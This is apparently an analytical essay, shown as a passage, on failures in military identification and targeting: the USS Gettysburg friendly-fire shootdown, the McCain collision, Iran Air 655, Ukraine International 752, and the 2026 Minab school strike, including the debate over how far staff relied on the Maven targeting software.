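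Most of that delay made no difference to the two jets, because an order would have had to reach the ship within about 40 seconds to prevent the second launch. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the Gettysburg was also tracking another friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The delay could have made a difference to that aircraft. The investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. That would have been hard to do in about 40 seconds, though easier if his staff could already see that the first track was a jet.

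### Did a correct identification get stuck in the computer?

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more troubling account in early 2025, before the Navy released its findings. He wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that an operator on the Gettysburg had identified the jet from its radar emissions. The operator apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the ship's computer system. If so, the operator would have thought the captain had the information, but the captain would have had no sign that anyone had sent it.

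This claim is unconfirmed. Eyer relied on people he described as knowing parts of the story, and TWZ, Air Force Times, Task & Purpose and Shukla do not repeat it in their accounts of the released investigation. Redactions could explain the omission, but the claim could also have been an early rumour that turned out to be wrong. Some of Eyer's other details are also in doubt. He reported that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, but Shukla's chronology records working links on the defending fighters and strike aircraft when they took off.

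Eyer was more accurate about the software in general. He wrote that the program connecting IFF to the rest of Aegis had reached the ship with faults nobody had disclosed to the crew, and that three kinds of message tended to get stuck in it: Mode 5 replies, electronic-warfare reports and the Link 16 messages in which aircraft identify themselves. Navy officials later confirmed a software problem affecting IFF, and the investigators listed the Link 16 identification messages among the ship's deficiencies.

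He also described a safeguard in which the ship automatically queries a target before launch, and its missile system will not fire at anything that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. This may have given false comfort, because the safeguard depends on the same IFF equipment that was failing. If the reply never reaches the system, the missile launches as it would against a real threat.

### The captain's decision and the fleet's software

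The investigators blamed the captain most. They found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They added that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly to correct a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16.

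Officials who briefed reporters the same day were more open about the equipment. One said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but "across the board", and that other faults in the Aegis software had posed risks to crews in combat. These statements are hard to reconcile with a summary that blames only people and training.

The captain still bears some responsibility, even if the fault was fleet-wide. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and if the fault was that widespread, many of their crews worked with it without shooting down a friendly jet. That suggests the fault was not enough by itself, although the Gettysburg's IFF may have failed more often than other ships' and some crews may have been lucky. The ship's logbook also recorded the failures. A captain cannot rewrite Aegis software, but he can make sure that each new watch hears about a fault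 that occurs eleven times a day, and he can require a voice check with the carrier before anyone fires at a contact near the carrier's landing path. The investigators similarly wrote that he had been able to understand and mitigate the deficiencies.

It is harder to say how much the captain could have done in the last two minutes, when his watch team had the wrong picture and saw little on their screens to make them doubt it. The investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but much of that information was on another ship. The finding against the captain is therefore more convincing about the week before the shootdown than about the moment he decided to fire. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted a share of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and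 its lack of proficiency, and that a better assessment would have encouraged a "questioning attitude".

The officials told TWZ that by December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. Its surface-warfare training organisation had begun 15 initiatives, and the officials described the software repairs as still under way. A current daily count of Mode 5 failures on a ship at sea would be more useful than the spending figure. It would also help to know whether the repaired system warns the watch when IFF fails, because repairs that make failures rarer without making them visible could leave crews less prepared for the next one.

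### The McCain's steering had not failed

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The ship was not identifying targets at the time, but the accident is relevant because an agency outside the Navy examined in detail how the crew lost track of what their own control system was doing.

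Several stations on the McCain could control the rudders and the propellers. The helm and the lee helm stood side by side on the bridge, each with a touch screen, and an emergency station called "after steering" was at the stern. Before dawn, as the ship was overtaking the tanker in a busy strait, the captain ordered the crew to move control of thrust, the power to the propellers, from the helm to the lee helm. The helmsman would keep the steering.

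Steering moved to the lee helm as well. Investigators never established who moved it, since both sailors working on the transfer said they were moving only thrust. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering, but control was at a screen within arm's reach, according to the Navy report recounted in The Diplomat (2017).

Transferring control between stations could also turn the ship, because the rudders swung to the angle set at whichever station took over. If a helmsman is holding a few degrees of right rudder to keep a ship straight and the next station is set to zero, the ship starts to drift left without anyone ordering a turn. The crew then shifted steering five times in two minutes between the wheel, the digital helm and after steering.

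The crew also made a mistake with the propellers. The two throttles could be "ganged", or linked, so that one control changed both. Some actions unlinked them automatically, but the written procedures did not mention this, and the technical manual did not explain the "ganged" indicator on the screen. The throttles were set differently for over a minute and nobody noticed, although displays of propeller speed were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge. A ship turns left when its left propeller pushes less than its right. The table draws on Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the NTSB and Navy reports, and on The Diplomat's account.

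| | Actual state | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Working, but at the lee helm | The helmsman thought it had failed |
| Steering mode | No longer backup manual | The officer of the deck thought it was still backup manual |
| Emergency override button | Would not send steering to the stern | The helmsman thought it would |
| Throttles | Set differently for over a minute | Nobody noticed the difference |

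The wrong belief about the mode did particular harm. The first step in the emergency procedure was to press a button that overrides the system and puts steering into manual. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, told the helmsman to skip that step because she thought the system was already in backup manual mode. It had been in that mode until 05:20:39, when steering moved to the lee helm, according to Professional Mariner, which quotes the NTSB report. The after steering station then took control for a second time and briefly turned the rudders hard enough to the left to help bring the McCain into the tanker's path. The ships collided at 05:24.

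### Why the McCain was in backup manual mode

Backup manual mode let any station take control of the steering without action by the station that had it. In the computer-assisted mode that the written guidance called normal, two people in different places had to act to complete a transfer, which would have made it much harder to transfer steering by accident. The McCain's captain had nonetheless made backup manual his usual setting. He told the NTSB that he thought it connected the controls more directly to the steering, and that other captains preferred it too. According to gCaptain, false steering alarms had led him to distrust the system.

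His distrust was understandable, but it removed a protection against human error, and he may not have known that. The officer who set the ship's training standards for bridge equipment did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles either. The lee helmsman and another sailor at the controls were on loan from USS Antietam, which had a different bridge system. The captain had signed the second sailor's qualification card on the day that sailor arrived. The ship's qualification standard did not require anyone to demonstrate a transfer of control. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

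The Navy at first blamed the crew and, according to Ding, reported that the software had worked as designed. The NTSB also found no mechanical or electrical fault that contributed to the collision. But it concluded, in a finding reproduced in PassageMaker, that the design of the touch screens had made the crew's errors more likely. Ding argues that the Navy defines software failure too narrowly, because a program can meet its specification and still mislead its users. A later Navy review partly agreed, and criticised designers for adding automation without considering operators trained on older equipment.

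The touch screens alone were not enough to cause the collision, since ships had used the system for years without a major accident. The NTSB named the probable cause as the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures. That seems fair, since a well-trained crew could probably have found the steering on the next screen, though a clearer screen could have helped even a tired, badly trained one. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones.

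### Where the two accidents differ

Both crews misread a lack of response. The McCain's helmsman turned the wheel, the ship did not respond, and he concluded that the steering had failed. The Gettysburg's watch saw no friendly identification and concluded that the jets were not friendly. In both cases the fault was in the connection. The wheel no longer controlled the rudders, and the jets' identity was not reaching the people who needed it.

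Both crews also lost information during handovers. On the McCain, control moved between consoles and nobody confirmed which console had it. On the Gettysburg, one watch did not tell the next that IFF was faulty. The McCain had borrowed sailors and the Gettysburg had spent only seven days with its strike group, so the people involved did not know each other's equipment or plans well, which made such gaps harder to spot.

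But the McCain's steering was working, and its crew could have learned what was happening from the screens and propeller displays on their own bridge if they had known how to read them. Training on those displays would have helped. The Gettysburg's crew could not have recovered a missing reply by studying the IFF display more closely. They needed to hear about the fault from the previous watch or check with a source that did not depend on IFF, such as the carrier's approach controllers.

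Teaching both crews to trust their machines less would not have been enough. More suspicion of IFF might have saved the jet near the Truman. But the McCain's captain already distrusted his ship's steering system, so he chose the mode that let one sailor transfer steering control by mistake.

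## How crews misread correct data: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system was working, and its recordings show an airliner climbing steadily on its usual route, but several of the crew believed an Iranian fighter was diving towards them. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176. According to Iran, the crew's screen showed the airliner in the wrong direction.

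### What Aegis recorded and what people said

The main source on the Vincennes is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team could compare what the consoles had shown with what the crew remembered, because the ship's data tapes logged each track's position, speed, altitude and IFF replies second by second, along with most operators' button presses.

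The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Iran's military also used the airport, and the airliner's route to Dubai led towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or later recalled by crew members |
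|---|---|---|
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | From 7,700 to 11,000 feet |
| Altitude at launch, 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet, climbing | From 6,000 to 10,000 feet, descending by several accounts |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode 3 only, code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100, as well as Mode 3 |
| Aircraft type | None | F-14 fighter |

Aegis did not identify Iran Air 655 as an airliner, though some accounts say it did. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type. The ship's radar operators couldn't even tell a large aircraft from a small one. The system's measurements were correct and fitted an airliner, which was climbing inside a 20-mile-wide civil air corridor and answering in Mode 3, but military aircraft can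 also use Mode 3 and fly in corridors. Local orders also told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" by default.

### How a stray reply became an F-14

Soon after take-off, the identification operator queried the new track using a separate IFF control box, which picked up replies from an area he had set over the airport. The area didn't move with the aircraft, so he had to shift it by hand. He left it in place for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew six or seven nautical miles. Atmospheric conditions that day were making radio signals travel much further than usual along the surface, and the investigators think that the reply came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas instead of the airliner.

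The box briefly showed a Mode 2 reply with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2 equipment. Aegis did not attach the reply to the airliner's track, but the operator announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit.

Others then repeated the F-14 identification. Several people thought they had heard it from the ship's signals-intelligence team, which denied reporting an F-14, so a single misplaced reading may have sounded like reports from two sources. Another operator typed "F-14" as the track's tag on the large screen in front of the commanders. Anyone who checked the screen to confirm what they had heard would have seen the same identification, although it was only a colleague's entry.

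The tactical information coordinator did query the aircraft again and got only Mode 3, but he still became one of the people most convinced that it was an F-14.

The label also affected the ship's radio warnings. On the military distress channel, the crew addressed an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them would have had little reason to think they were for him. The captain treated the lack of an answer as evidence that the aircraft was hostile, although the briefing for arriving ships had said that commercial aircraft wouldn't answer on that channel. The crew also called on the civil distress channel. Silence there was stronger evidence, but the investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening.

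### How a climbing aircraft seemed to dive

As the aircraft approached, sailors in the same room gave its altitude in radio warnings as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet. These figures were in line with the recordings and showed that it was climbing.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began giving range and altitude updates whenever there was a gap on the crowded internal circuit. He told investigators he worried the commanders would forget the aircraft during the boat battle. His console would have shown it climbing, but according to General George Crist, the head of Central Command, the coordinator reported that it was speeding up and losing 1,000 feet per mile.

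The investigators suggested that he may have swapped the range and altitude figures on his console, or called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes. The numbers fit both explanations. If someone hears ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles as thousands of feet, the aircraft seems to lose 1,000 feet per mile. He also remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Listeners who already expected an attack could easily have heard the falling numbers as a dive.

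The supervisor of the ship's air controllers also misremembered the airliner's altitude, recalling 7,800 feet at six miles. According to the tapes, the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. The ship's message to its superiors that day also gave the altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. The crew may therefore have remembered some effects of the missile strike as reasons for firing.

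Someone should have caught the false reports before they reached the captain. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had a console that showed the aircraft's altitude, but he passed on what he heard. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the people reporting. Rogers had also assigned him to talk to headquarters by radio, which left less time for checking. The officer who would normally have coordinated air defence had not finished qualifying for the post. The tapes show that in the last minute he repeatedly tried to assign a missile while his console displayed an instruction to select a weapon.

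Rogers was watching the boats. The large screens could not show altitude, so he relied on others to report it. One officer saw the track rising and told him it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment, but the track was still labeled an F-14.

On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, two crew members recalled that the ship's operators had judged the aircraft to be a commercial flight and reported this to the officer in charge of the watch, who didn't recall hearing it. The captain concluded that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and Iranian F-14s had no record of attacking ships. He then turned his attention elsewhere. Unlike the USS Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for it.

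### Stress, the display or a second aircraft

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist studied the testimony and proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit new information to what they already expect. The crew had good reason to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, its fighters had taken off during a naval battle in April, and intelligence had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. One of the ship's guns had also jammed, and the ship had turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and equipment to the floor. Scenario fulfillment would explain why nearly all the errors made the aircraft look more dangerous. But the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and stress alone doesn't explain why another console operator in the same room never saw a descent.

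The second explanation is that the display made the climb hard to notice. Between 16 and 10 miles from the ship, the airliner climbed 1,720 feet, or just under 300 feet per mile, and it covered a mile in nine or ten seconds. An operator who checked once a mile would have seen a number around 12,000 rise by 2 or 3 percent, and would have had to remember the previous reading to notice. After visiting a mock-up of the system, Crowe recommended studying an "ascending" or "descending" indicator for the large screen. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on that screen and a way to make the IFF query area follow the selected track.

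Both men still concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Ding rejects that standard, as he does in the McCain case, and again blames the way the military develops software. He has a point, since this design required operators to subtract numbers in their heads during a battle. But the lack of a trend indicator can't explain the whole error, because anyone who looked at a console that showed 12,000 feet could see that a report of 7,800 was wrong. A better display might have alerted the captain, who had no altitude in front of him, but the adviser already had the altitude in front of him and didn't look at it.

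Rogers offered a third explanation, that the crew had confused two aircraft. Dotterway (1992) supports him in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, and concludes that stress mattered less than the investigators thought. Aegis first numbered the airliner's track 4474. The Sides reported the same aircraft over a shared data link as 4131, and the Vincennes used that number from then on. About three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away as 4474. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would then have seen accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

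Someone called up the other aircraft's track for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew reported for the airliner and well above the airliner's real speed. This is good evidence that the crew confused the two aircraft's speeds. Confusion between the aircraft explains the altitude reports less well, because the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet and a single look could not have shown it descending. Its track also disappeared from the system about 40 seconds later, probably before the last altitude calls began.

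Fogarty's team dismissed a mix-up of track numbers because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have used the old number, 4474. The tapes also couldn't show what Rogers and his two senior advisers had called up on their own consoles, so the question remains open. Dotterway's statistical analysis compares the recorded data with what witnesses remembered, so it can't settle the question either if some of those memories came from the minute after the missiles hit.

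### Would the right altitude have stopped the launch?

Crowe doubted that the reports of a descent were decisive, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first one and the decision to fire, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also thought the crew would have treated an "assumed hostile" contact the same way without the F-14 label. Crist, however, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

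Crist's view seems more convincing. Rogers had told headquarters he would fire at 20 miles but held back because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, so he was still weighing evidence against an attack. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Fogarty also thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

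But Crowe told reporters that the captain never received the "clear evidence" he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. If Rogers required proof that the aircraft was harmless, even a correct altitude might not have been enough. The newspaper also reported that officials faulted one officer for not checking the information he passed to the captain. Central Command issued an administrative censure, but the secretary of defense ordered it withdrawn, according to the US Department of Defense.

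### A launcher that did not know where north was

Flight 752 took off from Tehran's main international airport a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran's forces were expecting retaliation, but the country's airspace was still open to airliners. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, recalls that Canada announced from its own intelligence that an Iranian missile had hit the aircraft, and that Iran admitted this only afterwards.

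Iran's aviation authorities published a factual report in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. The launcher was a Tor-M1, a tracked air-defence vehicle operated by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, the crew moved the launcher about 100 metres that day, which led to a 105-degree error in the directions it showed. According to Janes, the earlier report put the error at 107 degrees and attributed it to the crew's failure to realign the system with north after the move.

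The airport was to the southeast, at a bearing of 135 degrees. Adding the 107-degree error gives 242 degrees, which is between southwest and west. The crew therefore thought that the airliner was approaching Tehran from the southwest, where nobody would expect a departing flight. With an error of this size, an aircraft 10 kilometres away appears about 16 kilometres from its real position.

A misalignment of this kind would not affect the measurement of an aircraft's distance, height or speed. A launcher would still hit what it aimed at, because the radar and missiles share the same error in the direction of north. The display would have looked normal, and the equipment would have passed any test of whether it could track a target. The fault shows only when someone compares the display with a map or another unit's report, so it was as hard to notice as the Gettysburg's lost IFF replies.

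A report to headquarters could have provided that comparison. Janes reports that the crew tried to tell the air-defence coordination centre about the possible threat within 30 seconds of detecting it. Iran International says the operator could not reach his command and decided to fire. Headquarters might have told him that nobody else had a target to the southwest, or that an airliner had just taken off. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, he had no second source to check his radar against. If he knew that airliners were still flying, he had even more reason to wait than they did, because most aircraft near a working international airport are airliners.

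### What Canada disputes

Canada agrees that an Iranian missile brought the aircraft down but rejects Iran's explanation as incomplete. Its forensic team objected that Iran had accounted only for the errors of one missile crew. Iran's final report excluded the wider military chain of command from its scope and gave no information on how well the Guards had trained or supervised the operator. The team considered these factors essential to explaining the shootdown and preventing another, and cited credible information on failures by the operator's commanders.

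It is hard to accept Iran's conclusion that its measures to protect civil flights failed because of unanticipated errors in identifying threats. According to DW, the factual report blamed the misalignment on a human error in following the alignment procedure, and such a procedure exists because somebody anticipated misaligned radars. Lost contact with headquarters is also an obvious thing to plan for in wartime.

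The evidence on Flight 752 is also much weaker than the evidence on the Vincennes. Fogarty's team could check the crew's statements against tapes, but the public account of what the Tor's screen showed comes from Iranian authorities, who had an interest in limiting the blame to a few people. The misalignment would explain why the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction, but not why a single operator could fire at an aircraft near Tehran's main airport when he could not reach anyone to ask.

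### Where more trust in the machine would have helped

Kahn and colleagues treat their Aegis case as an example of bias against automation, the opposite of what they find in Patriot. They are partly right, because the Vincennes's crew should have believed the altitude on their consoles. But little in the testimony suggests that the crew distrusted it. Most didn't look at it and believed colleagues instead. The F-14 label also began with an operator trusting a machine's output too much. He should have relied more on the IFF recorded for the track and less on a reply that the system had not matched to any track.

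By Iran's account, the crew of the Tor already believed a direction that was wrong by more than 100 degrees, so trusting the system more would not have helped. General suspicion might not have helped much either, because they still would not have known which figures on the screen to doubt. They needed information from outside the launcher. If any other flight had left the airport since the launcher moved, it would also have appeared to come from the empty area to the southwest, and a crew that noticed this might have realised that the whole display was rotated. The airport's departure times would have been a more direct check, but the crew probably needed someone to answer the radio to get them.

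## When the data behind the display are out of date: the Minab school strike

Planners who choose a building to attack rely largely on records that may be years old, while even a crew that misreads its radar is working from measurements that are seconds old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American records still listed the site as a military facility.

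The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images, social media posts and verified videos that a precision strike hit the school at about the same time as others hit the naval base next door. The weapon therefore probably went where planners had sent it.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, and a UN mission also reported 157 deaths. The three counts from outside Iran's government are close, but they may share sources.

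### How a military record outlived the military site

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show dozens of people apparently playing in the yard. These dates come from Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of a July 2026 CNN report. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), which cites Reuters. This part of the story is the best supported because outsiders can check the public evidence.

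In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the database still listed the site as military. The Los Angeles Times, CNN and Bloomberg have all reported this, but they rely mostly on unnamed officials and may share sources. It is also unclear how explicit the note was, which matters because a note about a new wall would have been much easier to overlook than one about a school. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times report, says the note identified a school, but the article itself mentions only that the analyst flagged changes.

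The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on analysts to type in updates. Its intended replacement, MARS, uses AI and entered service in early 2026, years late, but official target data still depend on MIDB. According to The Decoder, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. The Minab record was therefore not the only outdated one, and other old records may have the same fault.

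Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". His letter relies on public reporting and adds no new evidence, but he was right to question the revalidation. Each review probably made the military label look better supported, even if nobody had added new information.

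Accounts differ on what the reviewers could see. CNN's sources said the intelligence on many targets was more than ten years old. *Minab School Strike*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation in the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal, says The New York Times reported that officials had used images about seven years old that did not show the school. Both accounts could be true, since a record and the picture attached to it can have different dates. But the same summary says that commercial images from 2018 showed a football field, brightly painted structures and markings for children's activities. A picture from about 2019 should have shown them too. Either the military's picture was older than reported, or it showed a school that nobody recognised. Newer images would fix the first problem, but the second requires someone to look for signs that the label is wrong.

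Reports also differ on how the building was labeled. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that one person familiar with the strike said the building was on the approved list as a factory. A second person said an arms depot was among the targets in the area, but didn't know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. Most later reports say the building was labeled as an IRGC facility.

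### From the database to the strike list

According to Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the IRGC compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance. It was probably on a list that the US built up over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would have asked for software to compare old and new images. But Albergotti's sources here were former military leaders describing the usual process, so their accounts don't establish what happened to this target's record.

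According to CNN's sources, analysts were rushing to update records on thousands of targets before the war. The analysts began with missile sites, aircraft and other targets that seemed most dangerous to American forces, many of which were mobile. They left many fixed sites until last because these do not move, and the bombing began before they had finished.

The analysts' order of priorities makes sense if the worry is that a missile will hit an empty field, because a mobile launcher's position can be out of date within hours, while a building's coordinates stay correct for decades. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, and an accurate missile will then hit the wrong people. The analysts' priorities addressed outdated locations but not outdated information about how buildings were used.

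Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That total covers targets struck with Maven's help, whether or not Maven found them. For example, a strike would count if a planner used Maven to match a missile to a building that had been in the database since before Maven existed. Some accounts blur this distinction. The Decoder says that Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Military Times credits the software with hundreds of strike coordinates.

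Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. But they may all have been relying on the same record.

### Four accounts of what went wrong

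The Pentagon has not published its investigation. In the CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen writes that the first two stages of the Pentagon's standard damage assessment indicated within a week of the strike that the US was responsible. A third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all relevant images and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage.

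The officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. In May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). President Trump later said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In November the US had still not acknowledged the strike, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter that cites legal scholars writing in Just Security. Accounts of what happened inside the military therefore come mostly from unnamed people. The people who maintain the database, the commanders who approved the strike and the company that built Maven all have reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

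| Account | Basis | Main failure | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March 2026 | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed changes in images and public information about the school | Little, because the site was fixed and already known |
| CNN, July 2026 | Three people familiar with the decisions | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that records were old | Not blamed |
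| Bloomberg, September 2026 | More than two dozen current and former officials | Old intelligence, a compressed schedule, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI | Some staff expected Maven to catch old or inconsistent intelligence |
| Palantir's reply to Bloomberg | The company's own statement | Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it | No evidence that its software was at fault, it says |

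Semafor's "humans, not AI" is compatible with Bloomberg's findings, because a person who wrongly expects software to check a record has made a human error about AI. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He is probably right about the search, because Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The claim about images is less certain, because software can detect a new wall without recognizing the school behind it.

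CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are harder to reconcile. If the databases already carried warnings, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to find stale records, and odder that confidence in the label stayed high. The warnings may have reached the senior officers who approved targets but not everyone who reviewed those targets. Or people may have treated a warning that a record was old as a record-keeping issue and still believed the label. Only the unpublished investigation is likely to settle which explanation is right.

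Palantir's reply concerns who is responsible for the data. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for the quality of the data it puts into Maven. They added that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract promises. Palantir may be right about the contract, but staff may still have believed that Maven was checking the data for them.

### Did Maven recommend the school?

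According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Other summaries of Bloomberg's work are more cautious. Hindustan Times describes heavy reliance on Maven but does not say that Maven recommended the school. The New Indian Express says the old classification entered the system, which then helped integrate information and prioritise targets. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate* (2026).

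Part of the dispute may be about the word "recommend". It could mean that the software picked out a building nobody had listed and proposed it as a target, or that it ranked a building already on the list as one to strike early. The first is very unlikely, because the site had been in the database as an IRGC facility for years. The second is quite possible, because ranking targets is one of Maven's functions. It is also compatible with the officials' statement that people make the selection. If it happened, Maven repeated the database's error and perhaps made it more prominent.

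The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, Maven may have recommended the site.

The false label came from a record kept by people, which was wrong before Maven used it. Maven was part of the planning, as senior officials have acknowledged in general terms (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), and some staff probably trusted it to find faults that it missed. There is no good public evidence that an image recogniser mistook the school for a barracks or that a language model chose it. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but this was months before investigators' concerns about over-reliance became public.

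AI may also have contributed indirectly. If Maven made it possible to strike ten times as many targets in a day, the military may have struck low-priority fixed sites sooner, before anyone had checked their records. In a slower campaign, analysts might have checked the Minab record before the strike. This is speculation, and it would be wrong if planners had always meant to hit the naval base on the first morning.

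### Why a missing warning is hard to notice

Reviewers made an error of commission if they approved the school as a target because Maven had ranked it as one, and an error of omission if they approved it because Maven had not flagged a problem. Bloomberg's account of staff who expected the software to flag old intelligence fits an error of omission better. If the reviewers trusted the database and didn't consider Maven at all, neither kind of automation bias explains much.

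A reviewer can ask why a tool ranked a site so highly, and an investigator can find the ranking in a log, but a missing warning leaves a screen that looks normal. What a reviewer can infer from that screen depends on whether a tool was checking the records. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records describe buildings that have become civilian. If a tool checks every record and catches 90 percent of the bad ones, two remain unflagged. If no tool is checking, all 20 remain unflagged. A reviewer who wrongly believes the tool is checking will therefore think the danger is a tenth of what it is. The Gettysburg's watch team reasoned in a similar way when it treated the absence of a friendly reply as informative while the ship's IFF was failing.

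It isn't clear what Maven could check in February. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further verification, so using old data would be a preventable configuration failure. Either Central Command's version had this function and someone failed to set it up or ignored it, or the version lacked it and staff expected a check they had never had. Palantir built further checking tools after the strike, which suggests that the earlier checks were at least incomplete.

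### Why commanders could bypass the warnings

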